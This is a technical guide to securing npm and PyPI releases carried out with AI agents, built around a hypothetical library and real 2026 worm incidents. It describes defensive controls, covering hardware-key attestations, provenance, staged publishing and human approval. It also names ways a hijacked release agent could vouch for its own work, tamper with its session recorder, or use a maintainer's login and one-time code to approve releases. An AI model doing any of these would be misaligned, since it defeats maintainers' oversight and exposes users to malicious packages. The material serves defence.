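The publish job can request identity tokens, so it should run as little code as possible. A separate job can check the attestation with read-only access to the repository, and the publish job can depend on its success. The *Immutable-release preflight contract* from extra-codeowners, an open-source code review project, recommends a similar split so that code that can publish a release cannot also produce its own evidence.

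| The pipeline refuses if | How the job checks | What the rule catches |
|---|---|---|
| A digest is wrong | Compares the commit with the tagged commit, and computes the test report's digest again | An agent that used a later commit, or a report that someone replaced |
| The signer is not on the list | Compares the signing key with the maintainers' public keys | A contributor, or a maintainer who has left |
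| The signer is an agent | Accepts only keys on hardware devices that need a person's touch | An agent that vouches for its own work |
| The attestation has expired | Compares the expiry time with the clock, and rejects any period over 48 hours | An old statement that nobody used or withdrew |
| The package, version or distribution tag differs | Compares them with package.json and the release request | A beta on its way to "latest" |
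| A field is missing or unknown | Compares the fields with a fixed list | A misspelt field that would otherwise switch off a check |

A signature does not show whether a person or an agent requested it, so the maintainers have to enforce the rule about agents through the keys. They should never put an agent's key on the list, and they should keep the list in the settings of the "npm-release" environment, which only an administrator can change. If the list were a file in the repository, an agent could propose adding its own key in a pull request full of other changes.

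Each comparison should be exact. extra-codeowners' *Container evidence release contract* requires the verifier to build the one signer identity it expects for the version being checked, and forbids a pattern that would accept any version tag. It also fixes the list of fields and the format number. A loose pattern is easier to maintain, but it can accept a signature made for another release.

The job should also block the release when it cannot complete a check, such as when GitHub does not return the test report. OpenClaw does this when the record of its test plan is missing or invalid, and the operator has to start a new validation. This will occasionally delay a good release, but the delay matters little for a package that publishes one stable version a week.

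npm will not enforce any of these rules, because trusted publishing compares only the workflow's identity. Other systems can require a custom attestation at a later stage. GitHub's *Enforce admission policies with artifact attestations in Kubernetes using OPA Gatekeeper* (2025) announced a preview of such a check for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on groups of servers. A company can use it to refuse any program without the attestations it asks for. That protects the company's servers, but it does not stop a bad version from reaching a public registry.

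Lantern-csv's check therefore depends on its own workflow file, and anyone who can create a version tag could replace that file with one that omits the check. OpenClaw avoids this by starting its publishing workflow from a protected tooling tag and passing the release tag to it as an input. A small project can do something similar by running the release workflow from the main branch, entering the version tag as an input, and letting only the main branch use the "npm-release" environment. An attacker would then have to get a workflow change past a reviewer to remove the check.

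### Signed records of what an agent did

An attestation describes the intended release, while a record of the agent's session describes what the agent did. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. A record contains the user's instructions, the model's replies, each tool call with its result, and the model's reasoning if the product exposes it. It can also include the commit the agent worked on and which lines the agent wrote in each file. The recording tool signs the whole record, so any later change is detectable.

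The proposal would help operators find differences between intended and actual behaviour after a session ends. This requires a statement of what was intended, so the attestation and the release agent's record work well together. If version 3.3.0 turned out to contain an unexpected dependency, the lantern-csv maintainers could look up the commit in the attestation, then search the agent's record for the tool call that added the dependency.

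The format has a contributor field that identifies each entry as the work of a human, an AI, both or an unknown party. An investigator could use it to see whether a person or the agent drafted an attestation. However, the signature protects the record only after signing. If the recorder runs on the same machine as a hijacked agent, the agent may be able to interfere with the recorder before then, and the signature will protect a false record. A recorder outside the agent's sandbox would be much more reliable.

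Session records also contain information that a release attestation doesn't need. Birkholz and colleagues warn that messages and tool results may include personal data, and they recommend keeping records for at least 12 months to satisfy the most common audit log rules. A public project should be cautious about publishing these records. Lantern-csv could keep them private and publish only their digests.

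The February 2026 version of the proposal was a first draft, which expired on August 29. The IETF treats such drafts as work in progress, not as established standards. For now, a project that wants these records will mostly have to save whatever log its agent product generates.

### Government requirements

The United States has used signed statements about software on a much larger scale. In 2024 it began requiring companies that sold software to federal agencies to submit the Secure Software Development Attestation Form, in which the chief executive or a designee confirms that the company follows certain practices, such as protecting the systems it uses to build software. In January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide whether to ask for the form.

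The form covers a company's practices, while an operator attestation covers one release. A company could sign the form truthfully, and its agent could still publish the wrong commit the same week. The form had one advantage, because a knowingly false statement to the federal government can be a crime, whereas a lantern-csv maintainer who signs an attestation carelessly risks little more than embarrassment.

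The EU's Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Since September 2026, manufacturers of products that contain software have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From December 2027, they will also have to assess their products' security, document the components and sign a declaration that each product conforms to the Act. The declaration covers the whole product and does not require a named person to vouch for each release decision.

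The Act largely exempts open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so three volunteers who maintain a free library probably have no duties under it, but a company that sells a product containing lantern-csv does have duties. That company has a 24-hour deadline, and it would save time if the library's maintainers could immediately show who had released a version, from which commit and with which known failures.

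### Objections to operator attestations

An operator may attest to something false after misreading a test report or believing a wrong explanation from the agent. In the lantern-csv example, the pipeline can verify the commit and the report's digest, but it cannot verify that the test machine caused the Windows failure. The best way to address this is to have people gather some of the evidence themselves. Apache OpenDAL, an open-source data access project, has a proposal under which reviewers rebuild a release candidate on hardware they trust, then record the exact revision and their results for the project's vote on the release. Agreement between two automated builds does not count as this verification. Rebuilding takes more effort than reading a log, but it lets reviewers attest to results they saw themselves.

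A second objection is that an agent using the operator's login could write the attestation itself. If an ordinary signing key is stored on the laptop, the agent could do this, and the signature would look genuine. A hardware key prevents it as long as the agent cannot touch the key. The lantern-csv release agent also runs under its own user account, which keeps it away from the maintainer's files and saved logins.

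At some point, an operator will touch the key without reading a plausible attestation that the agent drafted, and these measures will not help. Claude Code's users approve nearly all the permission prompts they see, and a request to sign is one more prompt. Signing four times a month is much less tiring than answering prompts all day, which is a good reason not to require an attestation for every beta. The maintainers can also ask the operator to write the "operator_checks" entries by hand. An operator could still invent them, but would have to do so deliberately.

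Narrow claims in the attestation protect the operator as much as the users. If a project used the signature mainly to decide whom to blame, a volunteer who signed for 17,675 changes would unfairly be held responsible for things they could not have checked.

Several attacks in 2026 would have succeeded even if the project had required an attestation. Cline's attacker published directly with a stolen npm token, bypassing the pipeline that would have checked for one. The attacker who took over the GitHub account behind keyv used the project's pipeline, so requiring a signature from a hardware key might have stopped that release. But the attacker could also push to the main branch, and could have deleted the check if it was in the project's own workflow file. An attestation is more useful against mistakes, such as an agent releasing the wrong commit or publishing a beta as "latest", and against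 a hijacked agent that cannot change the workflow.

OpenClaw's release policy includes no figures on whether the attestation has prevented a bad release, so the case for it rests on this kind of reasoning. A small project could not measure the effect alone. If one stable release in 500 went wrong, lantern-csv, which makes 48 a year, would have a bad one about every ten years. It can, however, count how often the pipeline refuses an attestation and why. If every refusal in a year were due to an expired signature, that would suggest 48 hours is too short. Even one refusal over a wrong commit would mean the check had caught the kind of mistake it was built to catch.

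## Producing and checking proof of where a package was built

The operator of lantern-csv signs an attestation before the package file exists. The pipeline then builds the file and signs a separate record, the build provenance. Few users will look for the Git tag that holds the operator's attestation. Provenance is easier to find because npm publishes it next to the package, and npm's command-line tool can check a whole project at once.

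### What the record contains

npm's provenance combines two open formats. The outer layer is an in-toto statement, a general format for signed claims about software. It has a format version, a subject (the name and digest of the file), a type that identifies the kind of claim, and the content of the claim. Since the subject includes a digest, the statement covers one exact file. The content follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), whose provenance format describes how someone built the file.

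This statement for lantern-csv 3.3.0 is invented and shortened. It uses plain names for formats and repositories, which real statements identify by web address.

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "pkg:npm/lantern-csv@3.3.0",
    "digest": { "sha512": "b81f03...c2e7" }
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": {
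        "workflow": {
          "repository": "lantern-data/lantern-csv",
          "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml",
          "ref": "refs/tags/v3.3.0"
        }
      },
      "internalParameters": {
        "github": {
          "event_name": "push",
          "repository_id": "581204417",
          "repository_owner_id": "90417733"
        }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "lantern-data/lantern-csv@refs/tags/v3.3.0",
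        "digest": { "gitCommit": "4be1c0...d10b" }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "GitHub-hosted runner" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "runs/18446990214/attempts/1" }
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | What it records | What a user can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The version and the digest of its file | The file they downloaded |
| workflow | The repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag | The provenance of earlier versions |
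| event_name | The event that started the workflow | The event that started earlier releases |
| repository_id and repository_owner_id | GitHub's permanent numbers | The numbers in earlier versions |
| gitCommit | The commit at which the workflow started | The version tag and the operator attestation |
| invocationId | The workflow run | The run's log on GitHub |

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that SLSA's format can hold more, including build parameters, environment variables and the digests of dependencies. npm fills in much less, listing only the project's own repository under "resolvedDependencies". A user therefore cannot see from lantern-csv's provenance which outside packages ran during the build, and would have to read the lock file at the recorded commit.

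npm's tool records the commit at which GitHub started the workflow, even if a later step fetches different code. Suppose lantern-csv runs its release workflow from the main branch, which makes the attestation check harder to remove, and takes the version tag as an input. The provenance will then contain the newest commit on main. The maintainers should start the workflow while the tagged commit is still the newest, or the provenance and the operator attestation will contain different commits even though the release is good.

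Programs that read provenance also have to handle an older layout, which GitHub described in *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023). According to a compatibility table in *Details on npm provenance*, npm 10.0.0 produces provenance version 1 on GitHub Actions but version 0.2 on GitLab.

### SLSA's build levels

SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. At level 2, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from each other and keep the signing secrets away from the project's own build steps.

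A package can be labeled with a higher provenance level than its build meets. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), StepSecurity called the TanStack attack in May the first documented npm worm to publish malicious packages with valid level 3 provenance. But the attacker had taken the identity token from the release job's memory, a kind of access that level 3 is supposed to prevent. npm's tool generates provenance inside a job that the project controls, so level 2 is the safer claim for an ordinary npm release, including lantern-csv's. On GitHub, a project can get closer to level 3 by building in a separate reusable workflow that the project's own steps cannot alter.

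### Signing without a stored key

A conventional signing key is one more secret to steal. npm and PyPI avoid it by using Sigstore, an open-source signing service with a certificate authority called Fulcio and a public log called Rekor. OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* explains the exchange, which on npm works roughly like this:

1. In the publish job, npm's tool creates a pair of keys that it will use once: a private key for signing and a public key for checking the signature.
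2. It requests an identity token from GitHub and sends it to Fulcio with the public key and proof that it holds the private one.
3. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the public key to the repository, workflow and commit. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the provenance statement and discards the private key.
5. It submits the signed statement to Rekor, which adds a timestamped entry that nobody can later change unnoticed.
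6. It uploads the package with a bundle that contains the statement, signature, certificate and log entry.

The log entry lets a user check the signature years later, because its timestamp shows the tool signed while the certificate was valid. The log also helps people detect tampering if someone compromises the registry, according to npm's *Generating provenance statements*. npm adds a second signed record, the publish attestation, which the registry generates when an authorised user publishes the version.

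The certificate is more reliable than the statement. Fulcio takes the certificate's details from a token that GitHub signed, while a program in the job writes the statement. Malicious code in a job with "id-token: write" can therefore get a genuine certificate and sign a statement with false contents. *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* (Benamou, 2026) lists the network addresses in a worm from August 2026, including those of Fulcio, Rekor and npm's token exchange, so the worm can probably produce its own provenance. A checker should use the certificate for any detail that appears in both places.

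### When registries create provenance automatically

| How the project publishes to npm | Provenance |
|---|---|
| Trusted publishing from GitHub Actions or GitLab, with a public repository and a public package | Automatic |
| A stored token in a GitHub or GitLab job on a cloud machine | Only if the project asks for it, for instance with "--provenance" |
| Trusted publishing from CircleCI | None |
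| Trusted publishing from a private repository, even for a public package | None |
| Upload from a laptop or the project's own server | None |

According to npm, a project can also turn provenance off with an environment variable or with one line in .npmrc or package.json. A coding agent could add that line by accident while fixing something else. A lantern-csv maintainer already has to review both files.

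PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub action produce them by default. PyPI checks each attestation during upload and rejects any it cannot verify. It added this requirement after a review found that neither PyPI nor its users could verify many of the older PGP signatures on its files (PyPI, 2024). Projects that upload with an ordinary token have no attestations.

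*PEP 740*, Python's standard for attestations, makes no recommendation on whether projects must provide them or whether installers such as pip should verify them. PyPI checks a file's attestations when it receives the file, but a user who installs the file may never look at them.

Few packages have provenance so far. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (August 2026) found attestations for the latest version of only 2.0–6.6% of packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, depending on the registry. Popular packages don't seem to do much better. *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (April 2026), one developer's check, found provenance for six of the 50 most-downloaded npm packages, two of which came from the same release pipeline.

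A company that required provenance for every dependency would therefore have to reject nearly all of them. A more realistic policy is to require it only from packages that have provided it before.

### What a user can check

The easiest check is the command "npm audit signatures", which verifies the registry's signature and any attestations for every package in a project. In npm's sample output, it checks 1,267 packages in six seconds and finds that all have valid registry signatures and 74 have valid attestations. The command does not flag the 1,193 packages without valid attestations, and it cannot check whether a package came from the repository the user expects.

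The user has to make that comparison separately. On a package's npm page, a green check mark next to the version leads to the source commit, the workflow file, the run and the log entry (npm's *Viewing package provenance*). Comparing these details with those of an earlier version takes a few minutes for a handful of important dependencies. If a package has never had provenance, the user can try the repository address in its description, but *Reproducibility is Not Enough* found no valid address for 14.7–42.4% of packages.

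Sigstore's command-line tool, cosign, can automate the comparison. The user supplies the repository and workflow they expect, and cosign rejects a certificate that doesn't match. Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance* gives an example in which the expected pattern ends at the workflow's file name, so it accepts any branch or tag. That pattern would accept a release from a counterfeit workflow on a short-lived branch, the method the Red Hat attacker used. Someone checking lantern-csv 3.3.0 should include the tag v3.3.0 in the expected identity.

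Repository names alone can mislead. Bloom Security tested npm's repository-name flaw by claiming an abandoned name, and its release carried valid provenance for the second repository to use that name, according to Help Net Security. A user who remembered the old name would have seen the name they expected. GitHub's permanent ID numbers would have differed, so an automated check should compare those as well.

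The rogue Cline release should have raised an alarm because it had no provenance, unlike the legitimate releases before it. Plate told The Hacker News that users should pay attention to the "sudden absence" of attestations. Attestations were also suddenly absent in March 2026, when an attacker used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular library for web requests. An installer that refused any version with weaker provenance than earlier versions would have protected its users as soon as the malicious versions were published.

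pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer, has such a rule, a setting called trustPolicy with the value "no-downgrade". An npm user can run "npm view lantern-csv@3.3.0 dist.attestations", which prints nothing if the version has no attestations, and repeat it for the version before.

The rule will produce some false alarms. A project loses its provenance if it makes its repository private or moves to CircleCI, and a version has none if a maintainer publishes an urgent fix by hand from a laptop. This is a good reason for lantern-csv to send even urgent fixes through the pipeline, since users who follow the rule would otherwise refuse them.

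### GHAPPIER

None of these checks would necessarily have caught the GHAPPIER release of September 9, 2026, when an attacker with a maintainer's account made every push to the main branch start a release. The package was dforge-mcp, which provides an MCP server, and the malicious version came from the project's real workflow. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported the sequence from CloudSEK's investigation:

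- The attacker used the account for 105 minutes in total.
- They changed the release workflow's trigger, which took three lines.
- Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so that it could publish with nobody present.
- Their first malicious version, 0.2.20, failed and broke installation.
- Their second, 0.2.21, worked and remained the default version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

The provenance was accurate. It contained the attacker's commit and is still in Sigstore's public log. CloudSEK said, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The malicious code was one line in a 99 KB file. It ran when a user started the server, so npm's new restrictions on installation scripts would not have blocked it.

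Users might still have noticed a difference in the provenance if the project's earlier releases had started from version tags, because the malicious version's provenance would have listed the main branch instead of a tag. Infosecurity Magazine does not report what triggered the earlier releases, and hardly any users compare this field.

CloudSEK advised users to pin the package at 0.2.22, to treat any lock file that specifies 0.2.21 as a sign of compromise, and to search for other traces of the attack, because the remote-control program it installed at the end deleted itself from disk. It also advised maintainers to set an alert for changes to a release workflow's trigger. An alert takes little effort and is worth setting up, but in this case a maintainer would have had only 14 minutes to see it and respond, which three volunteers cannot guarantee at all hours. Requiring a second person to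 approve every workflow change does not rely on anyone noticing in time. The attacker must not be able to switch that requirement off, so the maintainers' everyday accounts should not have administrator rights.

Users can also set npm or pnpm to ignore versions younger than a chosen age. A one-day wait would have outlasted the GHAPPIER release, but it would also delay urgent security fixes by a day unless the user made an exception for them. Waiting for a public warning would have been less effective, because no advisory had appeared in OSV or GitHub's database by the time of CloudSEK's report, 11 days after the attack.

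### The August worms

The worm that began in keyv on August 4 also started with valid provenance. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) gives the timeline in UTC. At 09:02 the attacker pushed a commit labelled as the release of version 6.0.0. It added two malicious files, an installation script to run them, and a test that required the script, which made the addition look deliberate. Twenty-one minutes later the attacker deleted the test. At 09:35 the project's unaltered workflow published the version with provenance that named the attacker's commit.

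The attacker had also studied how the project assigned distribution tags. The maintainer used a GitHub setting outside the repository to choose which major version was tagged "latest". The malicious commit changed the release script so that a value in package.json overrode that setting, which made version 6.0.0 the default.

A user reading keyv's library code would have found nothing wrong, because the compiled files were identical to those in the previous release candidate. Comparing the two packages would have exposed the change, since apart from the version number they differed only in the two new files and the lines in package.json that shipped and ran them. The command "npm diff" compares any two published versions, and a new installation script is a good reason to hold an update.

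By that evening StepSecurity had found 2,212 malicious versions across 444 infected packages, but two days later the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) put the total at over 1,300 versions. Of StepSecurity's 444 packages, 11 came from the first attacker's use of trusted publishing. The worm published the other 433 with credentials stolen from its victims, so a rule that blocks versions without provenance when earlier versions had it may have stopped some of those.

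On August 28, a related worm spread through @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, a code generator with more than 150,000 downloads a week. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, found that the attacker could publish without taking over an account. The project's release workflow started whenever someone commented "npm publish" on a pull request, and it didn't check who the commenter was. The attacker opened two pull requests and posted the comment, and the workflow then installed and ran their code in a job that could request identity tokens. The attacker published ten malicious versions this way, all through the genuine workflow. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* confirms that the release had valid provenance and reports that the worm could also republish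 itself on RubyGems and PyPI.

This provenance may have been less informative than GHAPPIER's. When a comment starts a workflow, GitHub reports the latest commit on the default branch, so a statement from npm's standard tool would have pointed to the project's own clean code. The comment trigger was also conspicuous, as was the size of version 0.5.4, which was about 136 times that of 0.5.3 (5.7 MB against 42 KB). npm's October changes have since closed this route.

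### Recording review and the part an agent played

In the GHAPPIER and keyv attacks, users needed to know whether anyone other than the attacker had approved the commit. SLSA's Source Track, which has its own set of levels, covers how a project controls changes to its code. The highest level requires two people to agree to each change. dfetch publishes a signed record that branch protection and mandatory review were in place when a commit reached its main branch. A sole maintainer cannot meet the two-person requirement, but lantern-csv's three maintainers can.

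Some users will also want to know whether an AI agent wrote or released the code. Recording who released it would be fairly easy, because GitHub's identity token already identifies the account that started the workflow, although npm's provenance omits it. If npm added that field and every release agent had its own GitHub identity, users could see when an agent had started a release. If an agent used a maintainer's personal token, however, the field would name the maintainer instead.

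Authorship is much harder to prove because GitHub records only which account pushed a line and what the commit's author field says, and anyone can put any name in that field. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that the August 4 worm used the author name "claude" and the message "chore: update config" for its commits, which may have helped them pass for routine agent work. A contributor can also paste in an agent's code without mentioning it. Even accurate labels for agent-written code would be of limited use, because agents now start so many of GitHub's pull requests that users could hardly avoid all the labelled packages.

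Build provenance is a poor place to record who wrote the code, because its value comes from facts that the build service can confirm. A separate signed statement would be better, and in-toto allows one because the same outer layer can carry any type of claim. Standards work is at an early stage. The agent session records that Birkholz and colleagues proposed to the IETF can show which lines an agent wrote, but the first draft has expired. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that people certify software modules that already have trustworthy provenance.

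A record of human review is the most useful of these options to a lantern-csv user, and the project can produce it with existing tools. The record has to count only people as reviewers. GitHub can accept an approval from any account with write access, so if the coding agent's account approved the release agent's pull request, the project would have a signed record of two-party review with no person involved.

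## Having a person approve the exact files

A maintainer approves a pull request before the pipeline builds the package that users will install, so a compromised dependency or a rewritten workflow can still change the package after approval. npm's staged publishing, which GitHub made generally available in May 2026, moves approval to after the build, when the finished package is in npm's queue.

### From the queue to the registry

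The release workflow for lantern-csv already ends with "npm stage publish". Version 3.3.0 would reach users in these steps:

1. The publish job uploads the package file to the queue under the "latest" tag. npm does not ask for a second factor, whatever kind of token the job uses.
2. npm scans the file for malware. Since September 2026, according to GitHub, the approve button has stayed disabled until the scan finishes.
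3. A maintainer signs in to npm, opens the list of staged packages and downloads the file to inspect it.
4. The maintainer approves or rejects the version, on npm's website or with the command-line tool, and passes 2FA in either case.
5. npm makes an approved version public and removes a rejected one.

The pipeline's identity token works only for the first step. npm rejects it even for listing and viewing the queue, so a release agent that acts only through the pipeline cannot see what it has staged. The agent can still watch the workflow and tell the maintainers that a version is waiting. OpenClaw's *Release process* describes a small program that checks a publication run every minute or two and stops when an approval is pending or a job has failed. The program only reads from GitHub and never approves anything.

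npm fixes the distribution tag when a version enters the queue. If the release agent stages 3.3.0 under "latest" and the maintainers would rather try it as a beta, they have to reject it and stage it again. The queue also reserves the version number, so a thief cannot swap in another file numbered 3.3.0 while a maintainer is inspecting the first one. The thief could still publish 3.3.1 directly, though, if the package accepts direct publishing from any token or workflow. Staging protects lantern-csv only because its settings rule that out.

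When someone stages a package that does not exist yet, npm immediately publishes a placeholder, version 0.0.0-stage, which anyone can see. The staged files stay private until approval. If the lantern-csv maintainers created the separate package for betas this way, its name would become public before they had approved anything. npm only recently began allowing new packages to be staged. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* reported in August that a package had to exist already, and npm's command reference still lists that condition.

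A version can wait a long time for approval, so the workflow should not keep running in the meantime. The maintainer of nuqs, a JavaScript library, had one version in the queue for a month and did not want a job idling on GitHub's machines. nuqs' *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* describes a release in three phases called draft, validate and finalize. A person starts the draft phase, in which the pipeline works out the version number, stages the package and opens a draft GitHub release with the notes already written.

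### Who may approve

Any maintainer with publish access and 2FA enabled can approve a staged version. npm's documentation does not require the approver to be someone other than the person who started the release, so a sole maintainer can still use staging as a check on the pipeline. The lantern-csv maintainers can agree that whoever signs the operator attestation will leave the approval to someone else, but npm will not enforce this.

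GitHub can enforce a rule like this earlier. A project can list required reviewers for an environment, and a job that uses the environment then waits until one of them approves it. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* gives the limit as six people or teams. Reviewers need only read access to the repository. By default, the person who started the job may approve it and administrators may bypass the rule, which weakens the protection, but a project can turn off both defaults.

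When self-review is disabled, GitHub bars the account that started a job from approving it. But if a release agent starts the job from its own account, GitHub will still accept approval from the operator who told the agent to start it, so one person can both start and approve the job.

Some projects want more than one approver. Apache Magpie's *Release-management workflow*, which covers agent-assisted releases, gives the Apache Software Foundation's default as a public vote that stays open for 72 hours and needs at least three binding votes in favour and more for than against. Projects outside the foundation can instead use signed approvals from a named list of maintainers. A three-day vote would be excessive for a small library that releases every week, but the vote makes it much harder for someone with one stolen account to approve a release.

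### GitHub reviewers and PyPI compared with npm staging

PyPI has no equivalent of npm's queue. *PEP 694* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022) proposes a new way of uploading packages that includes a staging area, but it is still a draft. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, this proposal and staged previews were both on the agenda of a 2026 packaging summit, and neither will arrive this year.

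| | npm staged publishing | GitHub environment with reviewers | PyPI staging as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval releases | A finished package file | A job that has yet to run | All the files of one version |
| Who may approve | Anyone with publish access and 2FA | Any one of the listed reviewers | Anyone allowed to upload to the project |
| May the person who started it approve? | Yes | Yes, unless the project forbids it | Yes |
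| Second factor at that moment | Required | Not part of the rule | Not specified |
| Ways round it | Any credential that can still publish directly | Administrators, by default | The existing upload method, which the proposal leaves in place |

The draft would let a project test its files before release and make them all public at once. It would protect less against a hijacked pipeline, because Warsaw and colleagues propose that any identity with permission to upload may also publish the stage. The workflow that staged a version could therefore release it immediately. Uploaders could also replace files until the stage is published, so a maintainer who had inspected one file could end up releasing a different one.

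Some Python maintainers want something closer to npm's design. In *Pre-Pep*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one participant asked for a PyPI setting that would hold every upload until a maintainer approved it on PyPI, "even if everything goes wrong on the GitHub side". Others mainly wanted a delay so that scanners could examine new files. Participants disagreed about who should see a staged version. Public staging lets outside researchers examine the version before release. Private staging, which npm uses, prevents anyone from installing it by mistake, but only the maintainers and npm's own scanner can examine it.

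For now, a Python project's nearest substitute is a GitHub environment with required reviewers, and with self-review and administrator bypass disabled. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, every current plan offers required reviewers for public repositories, but the Free, Pro and Team plans do not offer them for private ones. The approval still depends on GitHub alone. OpenClaw's release checklist prints an approval command if the logged-in GitHub account may approve, so approvals can be given from a command line, and an agent working under a reviewer's login could run the same command.

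### Keeping the second factor away from the agent

A second factor shows that a person was present only if no program can supply it. OpenClaw's release instructions for agents, in a third-party copy from May 2026, included a case in which the agent supplied it. The project published its package through trusted publishing, but moving the "latest" tag still required a stored npm token because trusted publishing did not cover tags at the time. A separate private workflow normally moved the tag. If that workflow's token was missing or out of date, the agent was to take the maintainer's npm login and one-time code from a password manager, log in as the maintainer and move the tag itself.

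The instructions required the agent to ask permission before any release step, keep the password manager in a separate terminal session, and avoid printing secrets in its transcript. These precautions reduce the chance of a leak, but the agent could still log in as a maintainer. npm accepts a one-time code typed on the command line when a maintainer approves a staged version, so the agent could have used the same login and code to release anything in the queue, as could an attacker who hijacked it during that step.

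A June copy of OpenClaw's instructions still included the fallback, although the details of the password manager entry had moved to a private file. OpenClaw's current release page does not mention the fallback and leaves credential handling to a private runbook, so the public documents confirm the fallback only up to June. The original reason for it no longer applied after September 30, when GitHub allowed trusted publishing to move tags. If OpenClaw still uses the fallback, it could now switch to a workflow that release managers approve.

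The fallback also fits poorly with OpenClaw's own rule on separating permissions. The current page treats repository write access, the right to bypass automated checks, release approval and production deployment as separate capabilities, and having one does not grant another. In the May and June instructions, only a named group of release managers could approve the publishing job on GitHub. A maintainer's npm login isn't divided this way, so anyone with the login and its second factor can approve staged versions, move tags and change the package's settings.

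Nous Research, which makes an open-source agent, also connected its agent to one-time codes, as OpenClaw did. Its documentation shows the agent reading an npm code from a password manager after a person approves the sign-in through the manager's desktop application. This approval is better than none, but the person has only agreed to unlock the password manager and has not looked at any package.

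For lantern-csv, a few habits keep the second factor out of the agent's reach:

- Maintainers use a security key or a phone, and do not keep one-time codes on a laptop where an agent works.
- They approve from a browser or device that no agent controls. GitHub also recommends approving from a trusted device.
- They never paste a one-time code into an agent's session. The code is not tied to a particular version, so the agent could spend it on a different one.

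A security key also protects against phishing better than a code does. The browser ties the key's response to the real website's address, so a counterfeit site cannot pass it on. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook credits this with stopping a phishing attack on PyPI maintainers that could relay ordinary codes.

### What an approval has to cover

The record of an approval may cover less than the approver believes. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examines approvals that cover a single file. Suppose a reviewer approves a deployment workflow, and the system stores the file's digest. The workflow runs a command that reads other files, one of which sets the permissions the deployment grants. If someone edits that second file to change them after the approval, the workflow's digest still matches, so the check passes and the deployment grants permissions that nobody approved.

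Hossen defines a run's authority set, A(R, t), as the repository files that the run is configured to read, given repository state R and task t. An approval that covers a set of files S is sound if S includes everything in A(R, t), so that no relevant file can change unnoticed. It is exact if S equals A(R, t), so that edits to irrelevant files don't cancel it.

| What the approval records | When it stops being valid | Weakness |
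|---|---|---|
| The digest of one file | That file changes | Misses edits to every other file the run reads |
| A digest over the whole authority set | Any file in the set changes | Someone has to name the set correctly |
| The digest of a list that gives each file's digest | The list or any listed file changes | The list may be incomplete |
| A commit | Any file in the repository changes | Cannot serve as a standing permission |

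To measure how often this happens, Hossen examined up to 500 commits from each of 20 public repositories in which the approved file depends on others. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same, so checking its digest would not have detected the change. In the repositories that build and publish packages, the same was true of 46 of 81 such commits. These were ordinary developer edits, not attacks.

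The overall share is uncertain because one repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and the figure falls to 43.6% without it. Hossen also selected repositories that split their work across files, so the average project may do better. The stricter check would have added only modest work, since a standing approval bound to the authority set would have needed renewal on about one commit in ten.

Hossen then tested whether coding agents could identify the set of files to approve. In June 2026, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote approval records for four tasks, eight times per task and record format. When the format allowed a set of files, the agents computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 usable runs, and 59 of the records covered every required file. For one cloud deployment defined in Terraform files, however, 16 runs produced five different sets, and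 two of the records contained none of the Terraform files and no sign that they were missing.

Asking agents to flag when one file was not enough did not help either. They raised the flag in 44 of the 48 runs where one file was not enough, but also in 15 of the 16 where it was. Newer models may be more consistent, but anyone relying on such a record would still have no way to spot a bad one. Hossen recommends that the checking program compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs. The agent's list can serve as a proposal.

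In two demonstrations on copies of real repositories, a check on the approved file accepted edits that a check on the authority set rejected. One edit gave a deployed role permission to write to a storage bucket, and the other lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero.

A release is an easier case than a standing permission because the project can pin it to one commit, as Hossen recommends wherever possible. If the lantern-csv maintainers run the release workflow from the main branch and type in a version tag, someone could move the tag after a reviewer approves the job but before the job fetches the code. Entering the full commit identifier instead prevents this, but it does not cover material from outside the repository, such as third-party actions, which need their own lock file.

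Approving a staged package removes most of this difficulty. The build has finished, so the approver can inspect the exact files, and npm will not rebuild them. The approved files still do not determine everything a user runs. If lantern-csv accepts any newer minor version of a dependency, users may receive a version released after the approval.

### Publishing the files that were tested

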